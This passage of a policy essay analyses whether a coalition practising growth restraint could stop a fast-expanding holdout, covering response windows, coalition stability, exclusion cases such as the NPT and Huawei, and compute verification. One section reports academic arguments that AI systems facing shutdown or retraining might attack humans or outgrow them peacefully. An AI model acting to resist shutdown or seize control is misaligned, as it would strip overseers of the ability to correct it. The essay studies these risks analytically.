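The coalition can keep the window open longer through conditional restraint, a policy of holding back only while everyone else does, with the capacity to speed up kept in reserve. Suppose the coalition matches the holdout's growth rate from time T onwards. Their relative sizes then stop changing, and the coalition's advantage stays at

(C/H) × e^(−(h − g)T)

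In the 99-to-1 race, where the coalition doubles every year and the holdout every six months, a coalition that matches the holdout's growth rate after two years keeps an advantage of about 25 to 1. If it needs 10 to 1 to stop the holdout, it can still do so for as long as it grows as fast as the holdout. If it waits four years, its advantage falls to about 6 to 1. It would still have 86 percent of the two sides' combined resources, but it could no longer stop the holdout, and it would have to grow faster than the holdout to regain that ability. That might happen without extra effort if bigger economies grow faster.

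T is the time when the coalition reaches the holdout's growth rate, which may be much later than when it notices the holdout. By Binder's estimates, a whole economy would need several years to reach full speed. A useful reserve would therefore have to include working machines, trained operators and spare power plants, all prepared in advance.

A reader commenting on Forethought's analysis of whether one country could outgrow the world doubts that a slow coalition could keep up by copying the holdout's technology. The reader argues that leaks, spying and imitation happen at a human pace and won't speed up a hundredfold just because a rival's research does, so the coalition could steal last year's designs and still fall further behind.

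Bostrom gives the singleton something like conditional restraint. It can allow experiments because it keeps the ability to intervene if they turn out badly. This kind of reserve power is more attractive than a coalition's ability to speed up and match a holdout, because the singleton doesn't have to join a race. The coalition can hold its share indefinitely by matching the holdout, but it can return to restraint only after the holdout stops.

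### Does power follow wealth?

The response window is based on the assumption that strength rises in proportion to wealth. Assadi's counterexample is North Korea. He puts its economy at about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has far more than a twentieth of South Korea's political influence because it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to bombard Seoul.

The difference in wealth is now even larger. North Korea's national income in 2025 was 1.8 percent of South Korea's, according to central bank estimates in The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026). North Korea may have assembled around 60 nuclear warheads and has material for at least 30 more, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Even with about 56 times the North's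 income, South Korea can't disarm it without losses it would find unacceptable. Assadi thinks a nuclear-armed coalition with 5 percent of world output might similarly have significant leverage over one with 95 percent.

A nuclear deterrent can close the response window suddenly. If a holdout needs two years to build one, the coalition has at most two years to act, even if the formula gives it 3.3. Once the deterrent exists, κ may be so high that no realistic advantage is enough. North Korea also illustrates the risk of leaving a major power out of an alliance. Its economy is now larger than it was in 2017, when the United Nations imposed sanctions, and The Korea Times reports that trade with Russia and China helped. But North Korea is hardly outgrowing the world, so a deterrent can protect a holdout from invasion without giving it the means to expand.

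The balance between offence and defence largely determines κ. Assadi argues that the more technology favours defence, the faster a leader would have to pull ahead to overwhelm everyone else. Technology that favours offence can remove the need for a large lead. If one nuclear power learned to block missiles and nobody else did, it might be able to conquer the world with the wealth it already had. If everyone could block missiles, a country with better conventional forces might be able to conquer the world instead.

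Strong defence therefore makes the coalition's own territory safer, but it also makes the holdout harder to stop. That difficulty matters most while unclaimed resources remain.

κ also depends on what the coalition is trying to do. Destroying a launch pad should take a much smaller advantage than occupying a country. History offers some evidence about the harder task. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied wars since 1800 in which one side had at least ten times the other's material power, which he measured by multiplying population by armed forces. The stronger side won 88 percent of these wars between 1800 and 1849, but only 49 percent between 1950 and 1999, according to a table in the French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013), a set of reading notes on his work.

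In a later book with the same title, Arreguín-Toft attributes the upsets to how the two sides fight. The stronger side's resources tend to decide the war when both use similar strategies, but the weaker side has the advantage when they use opposite ones. A coalition prepared to bomb large factories might face this problem against a holdout that spread its production across thousands of workshops.

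These figures probably understate what a determined coalition could do. Strong countries often gave up because they cared less about a distant war than their opponents did, and a coalition that expected to lose the future might care a great deal. The figures also leave out every case in which a weak country gave in without a war. But the stronger side had at least a tenfold advantage in all these wars, and it has lost about half of those fought since 1950. If stopping a holdout means occupying its territory, a tenfold advantage is not overwhelming power. If the coalition needed a fiftyfold advantage instead, the window would shrink from 3.3 years to one year.

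### The weakest link and the best shot

Economists have a useful way to describe how much depends on the last holdout. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguishes three ways in which individual contributions can combine into a public good, one that benefits everybody whether or not they helped to provide it. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the contributions, the amount of the good can be

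- their sum, x₁ + x₂ + …, under the total-effort rule;
- the smallest of them, under the weakest-link rule;
- the largest of them, under the best-shot rule.

Suppose three people contribute 3, 3 and 0. The outcome is 6 under the total-effort rule, 0 under the weakest-link rule and 3 under the best-shot rule. Donations to a lighthouse follow the total-effort rule. A dike around an island follows the weakest-link rule, because it is only as good as its lowest section. Deflecting an asteroid headed for Earth follows the best-shot rule, because one successful attempt saves everyone.

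Restraint is like the dike if nobody can stop a holdout. Even if ninety-nine actors hold back completely, the growth of the hundredth eventually determines what happens. In the shorter term, the others' restraint still helps, because a holdout that grows only slightly faster may take centuries to catch up. Economists call such intermediate cases "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contribution matters most but the rest still count. *Transnational Public Goods* finds that suitable institutions can increase cooperation in providing them.

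People tend to provide too little of any public good because each would like the others to contribute, but Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall is much smaller for weakest-link goods. The experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed this. Suppose two farmers can each pay 1 to maintain their section of a dike, and each gains 3 if both sections hold. If one pays, the other comes out 2 ahead by paying too and gains nothing by refusing. Neither can benefit from the other's effort without contributing, but each still has to trust the other, since a farmer who pays alone loses 1.

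This doesn't carry over to competitive selection, because the holdout doesn't share the harm it causes. Suppose two actors each give up 1 by restraining their growth, and each gains 3 if both do so. Mutual restraint then leaves each with a net gain of 2, but an actor that expands while the other holds back gains 4. The weakest link decides the outcome and also gains from it. The coalition can restore the farmers' incentives only by penalizing expansion by more than 2, which takes enforcement.

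Enforcement is closer to deflecting an asteroid, because if one member is strong enough to stop the holdout, nobody else has to act. If members have to pool their forces, the total-effort rule applies until they reach κ times the holdout's strength, and anything beyond that is wasted. Either way, not everyone has to sign. But Hirshleifer finds that people underprovide best-shot goods the most, because everyone can wait for somebody else to provide them.

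Leading powers may be less tempted to wait for others to act. Suppose the coalition expects to lose 60 units of resources to the holdout, and stopping it would take 5. If the coalition has 99 equal members, each expects to lose about 0.6, so none would stop the holdout alone. A member with a third of the coalition's resources expects to lose 20, so it would. An alliance of a few large powers can therefore be better at enforcement than a much broader agreement among small ones, even though it has less consent behind it.

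Such an alliance is vulnerable to splits among its own members. Forethought imagines a hundred people with equal resources, of whom 51 form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Nothing obvious then stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought thinks a shared ideology, or a single government able to stop its members from splitting off, could solve the problem. Bostrom's alliance of leading powers therefore needs to be stable, as he specifies, with members who believe they won't be the next to be left out.

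### When one failure is too many

The strongest case for covering almost everyone comes from technologies that leave no time to respond. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object. No agreement among governments would have been enough, because any angry student could have destroyed a city.

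Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps developing, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing serious crimes, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

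A few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the apocalyptic residual and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million. At one in a million, there would be about 8,000 worldwide. If governments monitored 99.9 percent of humanity, about eight would still be unwatched. If one person could release a germ that killed billions, eight would be far too many, so Bostrom concludes that even one state without the necessary controls would be unacceptable.

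Bostrom thinks halving the residual might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. If the residual has 10,000 members, the number needed could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Cutting the residual to 5,000 would then prevent disaster only if the number needed were above 5,000, and the chance of that is about 7.5 percent.

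Other dangers leave much more room for exceptions. Bostrom says that even if greenhouse gases did far more damage than they do, governments could tolerate a few polluters they failed to stop, because dangerous emissions take time to build up and courts could punish polluters afterwards. He also considers a world in which the first country to launch its nuclear weapons would escape retaliation. Coverage there would have to include every state with such weapons, but not every person.

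A growing holdout falls somewhere between the polluter and the person with the germ, because a single one could be enough to defeat the coalition but would need time to grow. The closest example in Bostrom's paper is a "runaway mob" that kills anyone who refuses to join and becomes stronger as it grows. Police could easily break up the mob on the first day but might be unable to a month later.

How much this resembles the germ depends on the speed of growth. Consider a holdout that starts at one billionth of the coalition's size, which at today's world output would be a workshop producing a little over $100,000 a year. With κ at 10 and the coalition doubling every year, the response window is about 27 years if the holdout doubles every six months. If the holdout doubles every week, which Forethought considers plausible at the limits of technology, the window is about six months. Any workshop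 in the world could then become a threat within half a year, and the coalition would have to prevent most attempts before they started.

Even this case for near-total coverage doesn't require everyone's consent. Bostrom says that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one superpower would in theory be enough if it were dominant enough to impose protective measures on the rest of the world in an emergency. He leaves others to weigh the dangers of concentrating so much power. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

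Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. This disagreement matters less when a holdout grows slowly. If industry can double no faster than once a year, a coalition doesn't need to watch every workshop, whether or not pathogens and bombs are making the world more vulnerable.

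### How much coverage is enough?

Overwhelming power is enough if the coalition can notice a holdout, agree on a response and carry it out while there is still time to stop the holdout. To do this, the coalition must be able to reach every actor that could expand, whether or not that actor has agreed to anything.

If an actor can expand and the coalition can't stop it without unacceptable losses, the coalition needs its actual consent. Each such actor has a veto, as a nuclear-armed state might. The coalition can offer it better terms, or match its expansion and give up its own restraint. But only actors with the means to expand have a veto, so even here the coalition doesn't need everyone's consent.

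If expansion depends on something only the coalition has, such as the machines for making advanced chips, the coalition can leave outsiders alone as long as it controls the supply. Once an outsider finds a substitute, the coalition needs either that outsider's agreement or enough power to stop it.

Nearly everyone must be covered in advance if a holdout could do something irreversible before anyone could respond. A holdout might release a germ, launch probes that nobody can catch, or start a factory that doubles every week. Promises would not be enough, because a single broken one could be decisive. The coalition would need controls that worked inside every country, including its own members.

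For slower threats, the formula gives the size at which an outsider starts to matter. If the coalition needs a year to respond, the holdout must still be small enough at the start of that year for the coalition to have κ times its strength at the end:

H ≤ C / (κe^(h − g))

If κ is 10, a coalition that doubles every year can ignore an outsider that could double every six months until the outsider reaches 5 percent of the coalition's size. For an outsider that could double every month, the limit is about 0.005 percent. North Korea's income is roughly 0.03 percent of world output. If it had no nuclear weapons, a coalition could safely leave it out of an agreement in the slower case, but would have to cover it in the faster one.

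## Does excluding an actor turn it into a defector?

A coalition can safely ignore a small outsider only while the outsider grows slowly. Exclusion from the coalition's markets and technology may give the outsider new reasons to expand, so the coalition could create some of the holdouts that it later has to stop.

### Four routes out of the coalition

A free-rider stays out because it can benefit from the others' restraint without restraining itself, like a country that keeps burning coal while its neighbours cut their emissions. An actor that refuses on principle rejects the coalition's aims or rules, and might stay out even if joining would make it richer. A cheat joins and then secretly breaks the rules. An excluded actor would accept terms like those the members have, but the coalition won't offer it such terms.

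Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, counts both staying out of an agreement and cheating on it as free-riding, and notes that economists' models usually cover only one of the two. Models of membership assume that everyone who joins keeps the rules, while models of compliance take the list of members as given. A coalition facing a holdout can't safely make either assumption. It can offer better terms to an actor that chose to stay out and inspect one it suspects of cheating, but it can bring in an actor it excluded just by reversing its own decision.

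### How big can a voluntary coalition get?

Economists have mostly studied this question in pollution treaties, which no higher authority can enforce. They call a coalition internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces the two conditions to a 1983 analysis of price-fixing cartels.

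Suppose there are ten equal actors. An actor that holds back loses 1 and gives every actor, including itself, a benefit of 0.4. No actor will hold back alone, and two holding back together would each lose 1 to receive 0.8. Three would each receive 1.2, for a net gain of 0.2. If one of the three left, the other two would stop as well, so the one that left would lose its 0.2. The seven outsiders each receive 1.2 without holding back. An outsider that joined would net only 0.6, so the coalition stays at three, although all ten actors would net 3 each if everyone joined.

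| Benefit to everyone when one actor holds back | Stable coalition | Each member's net gain | Each outsider's gain | Each actor's net gain if all ten join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.22 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.11 | 10 | 0.1 | n/a | 0.1 |

All ten actors join only in the bottom row, where the agreement is worth almost nothing. If one left, the other nine would lose money by holding back, so they would give up. In the top row, a coalition of all ten could threaten to dissolve if anyone left, but the threat is not credible because the remaining nine would still gain 2.6 each by continuing to hold back.

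Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) reached the same conclusion with more general models, finding that agreements without outside enforcement stay large mainly when they achieve little. According to Grabisch and colleagues, Barrett's paper and a 1993 one by Carraro and Siniscalco found that typically only two or three countries would join. A 2006 paper put the maximum at four under common economic assumptions. Models with different kinds of countries can produce bigger coalitions, but the extra members contribute little. A cost for leaving can also make a stable coalition larger.

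The trade-off between depth and participation may be less strict for real treaties. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues argue in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* that it is too simple, because a treaty can be demanding in several ways, such as how precise its obligations are and how it settles disputes. Requiring tougher inspections might not drive countries away as requiring deeper cuts would.

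A coalition can attract more members by offering a benefit that outsiders can't have, but the threat of exclusion restrains only actors that can get in by following the rules. Suppose that, in the top row, membership also brings trade worth 0.7. Once nine actors have joined, the tenth gets 3.7 by joining and 3.6 by staying out and expanding, so it joins and holds back. If the nine refuse to admit it, it can't get the 0.7 whatever it does. It then gets 3 by holding back alone and 3.6 by expanding, so it expands, and each of the nine ends up with 3.3 instead of 3.7.

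Yet excluding some actors can make a coalition more stable. Under open membership, a coalition cannot refuse anyone, so newcomers can upset an arrangement that suited the existing members. *The effect of membership rules and voting schemes* (Finus, Altamirano-Cabrera and van Ierland, 2005) compared membership rules in a climate model with twelve world regions. Coalitions with exclusive membership, which could refuse applicants, did better than open ones, and did better still if every member had to approve each applicant. *How the Rules of Coalition Formation Affect Stability of International Environmental Agreements* reports that exclusive membership also increases stability for countries that differ in any way.

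These results are a good argument against admitting everyone automatically. But models like these hold each country's preferences and technology fixed, so an excluded country can't become more hostile or build new industries, which are the responses a restrained coalition has most reason to worry about.

### Why exclusion might speed up an outsider

An outsider may expand because it fears the coalition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions the hypothesis that Germany's fear of a rising Russia helped cause the First World War. Russia might have prevented the war by promising not to expand its influence, but it couldn't make such a promise credible. A coalition that practises conditional restraint has a similar problem, because an excluded actor can't be sure the coalition won't use its spare factories and power plants to overwhelm it. Fast growth or a nuclear deterrent could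 then be sensible self-protection, even for an actor that doesn't want to dominate anyone.

Exclusion also forces an outsider to make things it used to buy. This is expensive and slows it down at first, but once it has its own suppliers, the coalition can no longer threaten it with an embargo. Excluded actors can also trade with each other. Suppose a coalition has 90 percent of the world's output and ten excluded actors have 1 percent each. If an economy has to double three times before its growth rate doubles, each outsider acting alone would need a growth coefficient about 4.5 times the coalition's to catch up. If the outsiders formed a single trading bloc, they would need only about 2.1 times the coalition's coefficient. They could nearly achieve that by reinvesting all their output while the coalition reinvested half of its own. A coalition of democracies that shut out every other country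 would run this risk from the start.

Restraint by some actors can raise an outsider's returns. When some countries burn less fuel, its price falls and other countries burn more. Factories may also move to places with looser rules. Economists call both effects carbon leakage. If members cut emissions by 100 tonnes and outsiders emit 15 tonnes more as a result, the leakage rate is 15 percent. Economic models of climate policy commonly give rates between 5 and 20 percent.

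A coalition that limited industrial growth would similarly buy less copper, energy and machinery, which would make them cheaper for the holdout. In the earlier example, a 1 percent holdout that doubled every year took about 17 years to catch up with a coalition that doubled every 20 months. If cheaper supplies raised the holdout's growth rate by a fifth, it would take about 11 years. An embargo could stop the holdout from buying the cheap supplies, but it would also push the holdout to produce its own.

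Fishing countries face a related difficulty, which economists call the new-member problem. Suppose ten countries each give up $10 million of catch to let a fish stock recover, and the recovered stock is worth an extra $120 million. Split equally, this gives each country a net gain of $2 million. If five newcomers then claim equal shares, each country gets $8 million, and the original ten lose $2 million each. Under the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, regional fishing organisations must be open to countries with a real interest in the fishery. Members who expect newcomers have less reason to let the stock recover. But countries they keep out may fish on the high seas without accepting any limits, and the recovered stock makes this more profitable.

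### Did exclusion create the rivals?

Showing that exclusion causes defection requires evidence that an actor was more likely to expand outside the coalition than inside it. Governments tend to exclude countries they already consider rivals, so many excluded actors would probably have expanded anyway.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets the five countries that tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 keep their weapons and bars all other members from having them. In return, the others get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will work towards disarmament. More than 180 countries have joined as non-nuclear members, and nearly all of them have kept to the terms. Unequal terms don't turn most actors into defectors, at least when membership offers something in return.

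India is a better case for the theory. It objected to the treaty as discriminatory and never joined. Its first nuclear test, in 1974, came too late for it to qualify as one of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, so it could have joined only by giving up the bomb. Supplier countries responded to the test by restricting nuclear exports, and India relied more on its own reactors and fuel plants. But India's nuclear programme was older than the treaty, and China's first test, in 1964, had given India a strong security reason to want a weapon.

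China's space programme also began too early for exclusion to explain it. The Chinese government approved a crewed programme leading to a space station in 1992, and its first astronaut reached orbit in 2003. American law has largely barred NASA from working directly with China only since 2011. China launched its first experimental space station later that year, completed a permanent one in 2022 and is recruiting partners for its planned lunar base. The law probably affected what form the programme took more than whether it existed. With no way into American-led projects, China had more reason to build every part itself and to offer other countries a place in its own projects.

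Computer chips provide stronger evidence, because Chinese companies that had been buying from abroad changed suppliers when they lost access. Huawei, a Chinese technology company, bought $2.5 billion of chips a year from Intel before the United States restricted the company in 2019. Znews' *Mỹ không hạ được Huawei*, which summarises a New York Times report, says Huawei's founder sped up work on a domestic supply chain from about 2021. The United States has also barred Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best AI chips, and Chinese chipmakers from buying the best manufacturing equipment.

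These controls have given Chinese chipmakers a large protected market. Mint's *Huawei’s Plan to Become China’s Nvidia* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that domestic companies will have 86 percent of China's AI chip market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025. Huawei says its AI chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Mint also quotes Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, on the company's reasoning: "We can't be at the mercy of others forever."

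The controls have also slowed China. Znews cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Huawei's chips will provide less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia's in 2026. Huawei is unlikely to match Nvidia's current output before about 2030, and even that would require it to double production roughly every ten months. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data centre. But DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still train their models largely on Nvidia's chips, and Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand.

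A coalition can't withhold ideas as easily as chips. Forethought notes that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model was alone enough to make similar systems much easier to reproduce, because it included a graph of how performance improved with more computing. Rivals can also train their own models on the output of any model that a company sells access to. Denying rivals technology therefore seems most likely to help a coalition that needs an advantage for a few years, because in a contest lasting decades the excluded side has time to develop its own replacements.

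Huawei's history partly supports the reverse explanation. In May 2019, the head of its chip unit told staff that the company had spent about a decade preparing to lose foreign supplies and had already designed backup chips, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Sky News Arabia's *عودة هواوي القوية تختبر حدود القيود الأميركية على الرقائق*. The 2019 restrictions can't have started that work. Bradsher and Satariano report in *Huawei is becoming more indispensable for China’s AI* that a US jury has since found Huawei guilty of stealing trade secrets and evading sanctions on Iran. Huawei rejects the verdicts, but if they are right, the United States excluded a company that was already breaking its rules.

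However, Huawei designed the backup chips because it feared losing its suppliers. The fear of exclusion can therefore have the same effect as exclusion, years earlier. Nobody can know what Huawei would have done over the past decade if it had felt secure. No coalition in these cases turned away an actor that had offered to restrain itself on the same terms as everyone else. There is fairly good evidence that exclusion makes existing rivals more self-sufficient, but only weak evidence that it turns willing partners into rivals.

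### AI systems as the excluded party

AI systems have no legal rights, so they can't be parties to an agreement even if they would keep to it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that this would give capable AIs a reason to defect if their goals differed from people's. A company that owned such an AI would profit from switching it off or retraining it, and the courts and police would support the company. The threat of punishment would hardly deter an AI that already expected to lose everything.

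They illustrate this with a game in which humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. An attack means any attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, including a shutdown. If both sides ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each.

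Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough. AIs would have little reason to trust humans to keep honouring it, and it would benefit AIs only at humans' expense. A contract not to fight wouldn't work either, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. They propose giving AIs the rights to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than a successful attack.

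This calculation ignores impatience. Enough impatience would make any number of trades insufficient, though Salib and Goldstein think it would generally just increase the number needed. If each trade is worth slightly less than the one before because it comes later, even an endless series has a finite total value. In their example, that value drops below 5,000 if the discount is more than 0.06 percent per trade. Cooperation therefore remains worthwhile at discount rates up to nearly 20 percent a year if trades happen daily, but only up to about 0.7 percent a year if they happen monthly.

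A bigger problem is that trade would also make the AIs stronger. Salib and Goldstein reply that war would still be costly. Suppose it destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side then expects to get 40 percent of the original total from a war, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each more. AIs might also keep trading with people after surpassing them at every task, because an AI whose time is extremely valuable gains by leaving less valuable work to people. Salib and Goldstein suggest recognising AIs' rights only while the AIs don't use their wealth to become more dangerous.

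But the terms of peace would get worse for humans as the AIs grew. If the AIs had a 90 percent chance of winning the same war, they would expect to get 72 percent by fighting, so peace could leave humans with at most 28 percent. Cooperation in the model also requires that nobody know when the game will end. If people expected the AIs to become unbeatable in five years, they would have a reason to attack before then, and the AIs would have a reason to attack before people did.

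A commenter on *Beyond Control*, an essay that makes a similar case for AI rights, expects AIs to outgrow humanity until they can ignore it. A reply to *Give AIs a stake in the future* adds that people could own capital and still lose control of their governments and culture. This peaceful loss of control is the main difficulty for the first-expander argument. If AIs owned 1 percent of the world's capital and their holdings doubled every six months while everyone else's doubled every year, they would own half of it within seven years without breaking a contract. Rights could remove a motive for violence, but a restrained coalition would also need its AI members to accept limits on growth. Salib and Goldstein's condition would provide such limits only if the law treated great wealth as a danger in itself.

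*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further by proposing that AIs own their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and the computers they need to exist. This would give them a reason to remain loyal, because the same rules would protect them from each other. *The case for AI property rights* similarly argues that anyone who violates others' rights puts their own at risk. This could lead AIs to help stop a holdout among them, as long as no single AI becomes strong enough to do without protection. Thompson (2025) is more optimistic even about an AI that strong. His model in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* suggests that even a superintelligence that wants to acquire as much as possible would often stop short of taking everything, out of self-interest.

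Critics including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari worry that giving AIs rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) answers that the law already allows governments to quarantine people or detain them before trial. Alexander and Simon argue that American law would allow a similar suspension of an AI with rights if its weights and current state were preserved so that it could resume later. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. If they are right, a coalition could admit AIs and still stop one that broke the rules.

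### The danger of letting everyone in

A member that joins in bad faith can learn what inspectors look for, use the coalition's technology and work in secret while everyone else holds back. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let inspectors visit its declared sites while it ran a secret weapons programme. The inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

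*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a similar risk in an agreement between two countries to pause advanced AI development. The leader's best AI stops improving, but the supply of computing power keeps growing, so a secret project to match that AI would take less time the later it started. A project that needed a year with today's computers might need only six months once computing power had doubled, which would leave the other country less time to respond. Cooperation becomes unsustainable when the monitoring needed to deter a secret project costs more than either country gains from the agreement. In one of Gan's examples, this happens after just under 19 months.

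*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging an agreement by how much it increases the first defector's chance of winning the race. An agreement that relies on verification may look less stable at first, because a member could defect suddenly, whereas limits built into the chips might slow a defector down.

A coalition deciding whether to admit an actor has to compare two risks. Let q be the chance that the actor expands if excluded, and L the resulting loss to the coalition. Let p be the chance that it cheats if admitted, and M the loss from that. M is probably larger than L, because a cheat has had access to the coalition's secrets. Admission has the lower expected cost if

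pM < qL

If the actor is 80 percent likely to expand outside the coalition, and cheating inside it would do twice as much damage as open expansion, the coalition should admit the actor as long as the chance of cheating is below 40 percent. An actor already determined to compete might be nearly as likely to cheat inside as to expand outside, so admitting it would be a mistake. But the coalition could share its technology in stages, as a new member proved reliable. If this reduced the damage from cheating to a quarter more than the damage from open expansion, the coalition could accept up to a 64 percent chance of cheating.

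## Could a holdout be detected in time?

Admitting new members in stages works only if the coalition can tell which of them are keeping the rules. The coalition must also be able to detect what outsiders are building, because even with overwhelming power it can't stop a factory it doesn't know about.

A coalition can watch the inputs to expansion, such as advanced chips, power stations, machine tools and rocket launches. It can watch the activity itself, such as a large AI training run or a factory turning out more factories. Or it can wait for the effects, such as pollution, waste heat, a new weapon or exports that nobody else can match on price. Inputs appear first but prove little, since a data centre that could train a forbidden AI might be forecasting the weather. Effects are much better proof, but by the time they appear the holdout may be too big to stop.

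### How early is early enough?

*Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks essay on arms control and AI, raises the question of whether a monitoring scheme would detect violations soon enough to be useful. A holdout would need to be detected early in the response window.

AI chip counts allow a rough estimate of how long a coalition would have to stop a holdout after detecting it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and concludes that satellites can reliably spot a data centre once it holds about 10,000 of them, or 0.05 percent of the total. The estimate assumes that chips measure strength, that the coalition's strength doubles every year, and that the coalition needs a tenfold advantage to stop the holdout. If the holdout is detected at 10,000 chips and doubles every six months, the coalition has about 7.6 years to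 act. If the holdout doubles every month, the coalition has about eight months.

### Tracking the chips

The supply chain is the easiest place to watch. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, ASML alone makes the machines that print them, and three companies make the fast memory they need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards. Scher and Thiergart think this would work better than searching for secret data centres, partly because many small sites may soon be able to train a model together.

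A chip registry would miss chips sold before it began. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect much of the rest to be traceable, leaving about a million, or 5 percent, unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could be roughly that large at most. This limit offers little reassurance, because if the coalition needs a year to respond, 5 percent is the most it could safely overlook even with the slower of the two holdouts. But nobody has shown that such a cluster exists, and hiding even a tenth of those chips in one place would be difficult.

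*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware-based methods by how close they are to use and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. The table combines these ratings with those in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and in other recent reviews.

| Method | What it observes | Readiness | Main weakness |
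|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Where each new chip goes | Needs engineering but no new science | Misses older chips |
| Data-centre inspection | Declared sites | Available now | Needs the host's consent and many inspectors |
| Satellite images | Buildings and cooling equipment | Available now | Misses small sites |
| Power monitoring | Electricity use | Available now for rough detection | Many other users draw similar power |
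| Taps and sensors attached to equipment | Data traffic and power use inside a site | Pilots under way | Unproven against a determined state |
| Metering built into chips | The work each chip does | Years away | Older chips lack it |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the staff know | Available now | Depends on how loyal the staff are |

Inspectors could start as soon as governments let them in, counting the chips at each declared site and leaving cameras to show that none had gone missing. Software could also check where a chip is. A server sends the chip a coded challenge, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough answer proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that setting this up and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. But a government that defeated the chip's security could fake the answers, and the Machine Intelligence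 Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Chips could meter their own work, but manufacturers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such chips and another 4 years to get enough of them into use. Separate devices attached to existing equipment could be ready sooner. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every data cable that enters or leaves a data centre and recording a digital fingerprint of the data. An inspector could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility check it. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

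Inspections reveal secrets, an old problem in arms control that this design tries to solve. War on the Rocks points out that even summary records of chip use could show a rival how quickly a laboratory works or how reliable a country's computers are. Better analysis makes cheating easier to find but also lets the inspecting side learn more than it was supposed to.

Companies have begun testing some of these devices. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which puts network taps on a rack of Nvidia chips, and a separate testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible.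 In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues still describe the methods as varying in maturity.

Baker and colleagues note that a rational cheat will exploit whichever part of the system is least likely to catch it, which makes verification a weakest-link problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden sites will be the first part to fail.

### A shrinking target

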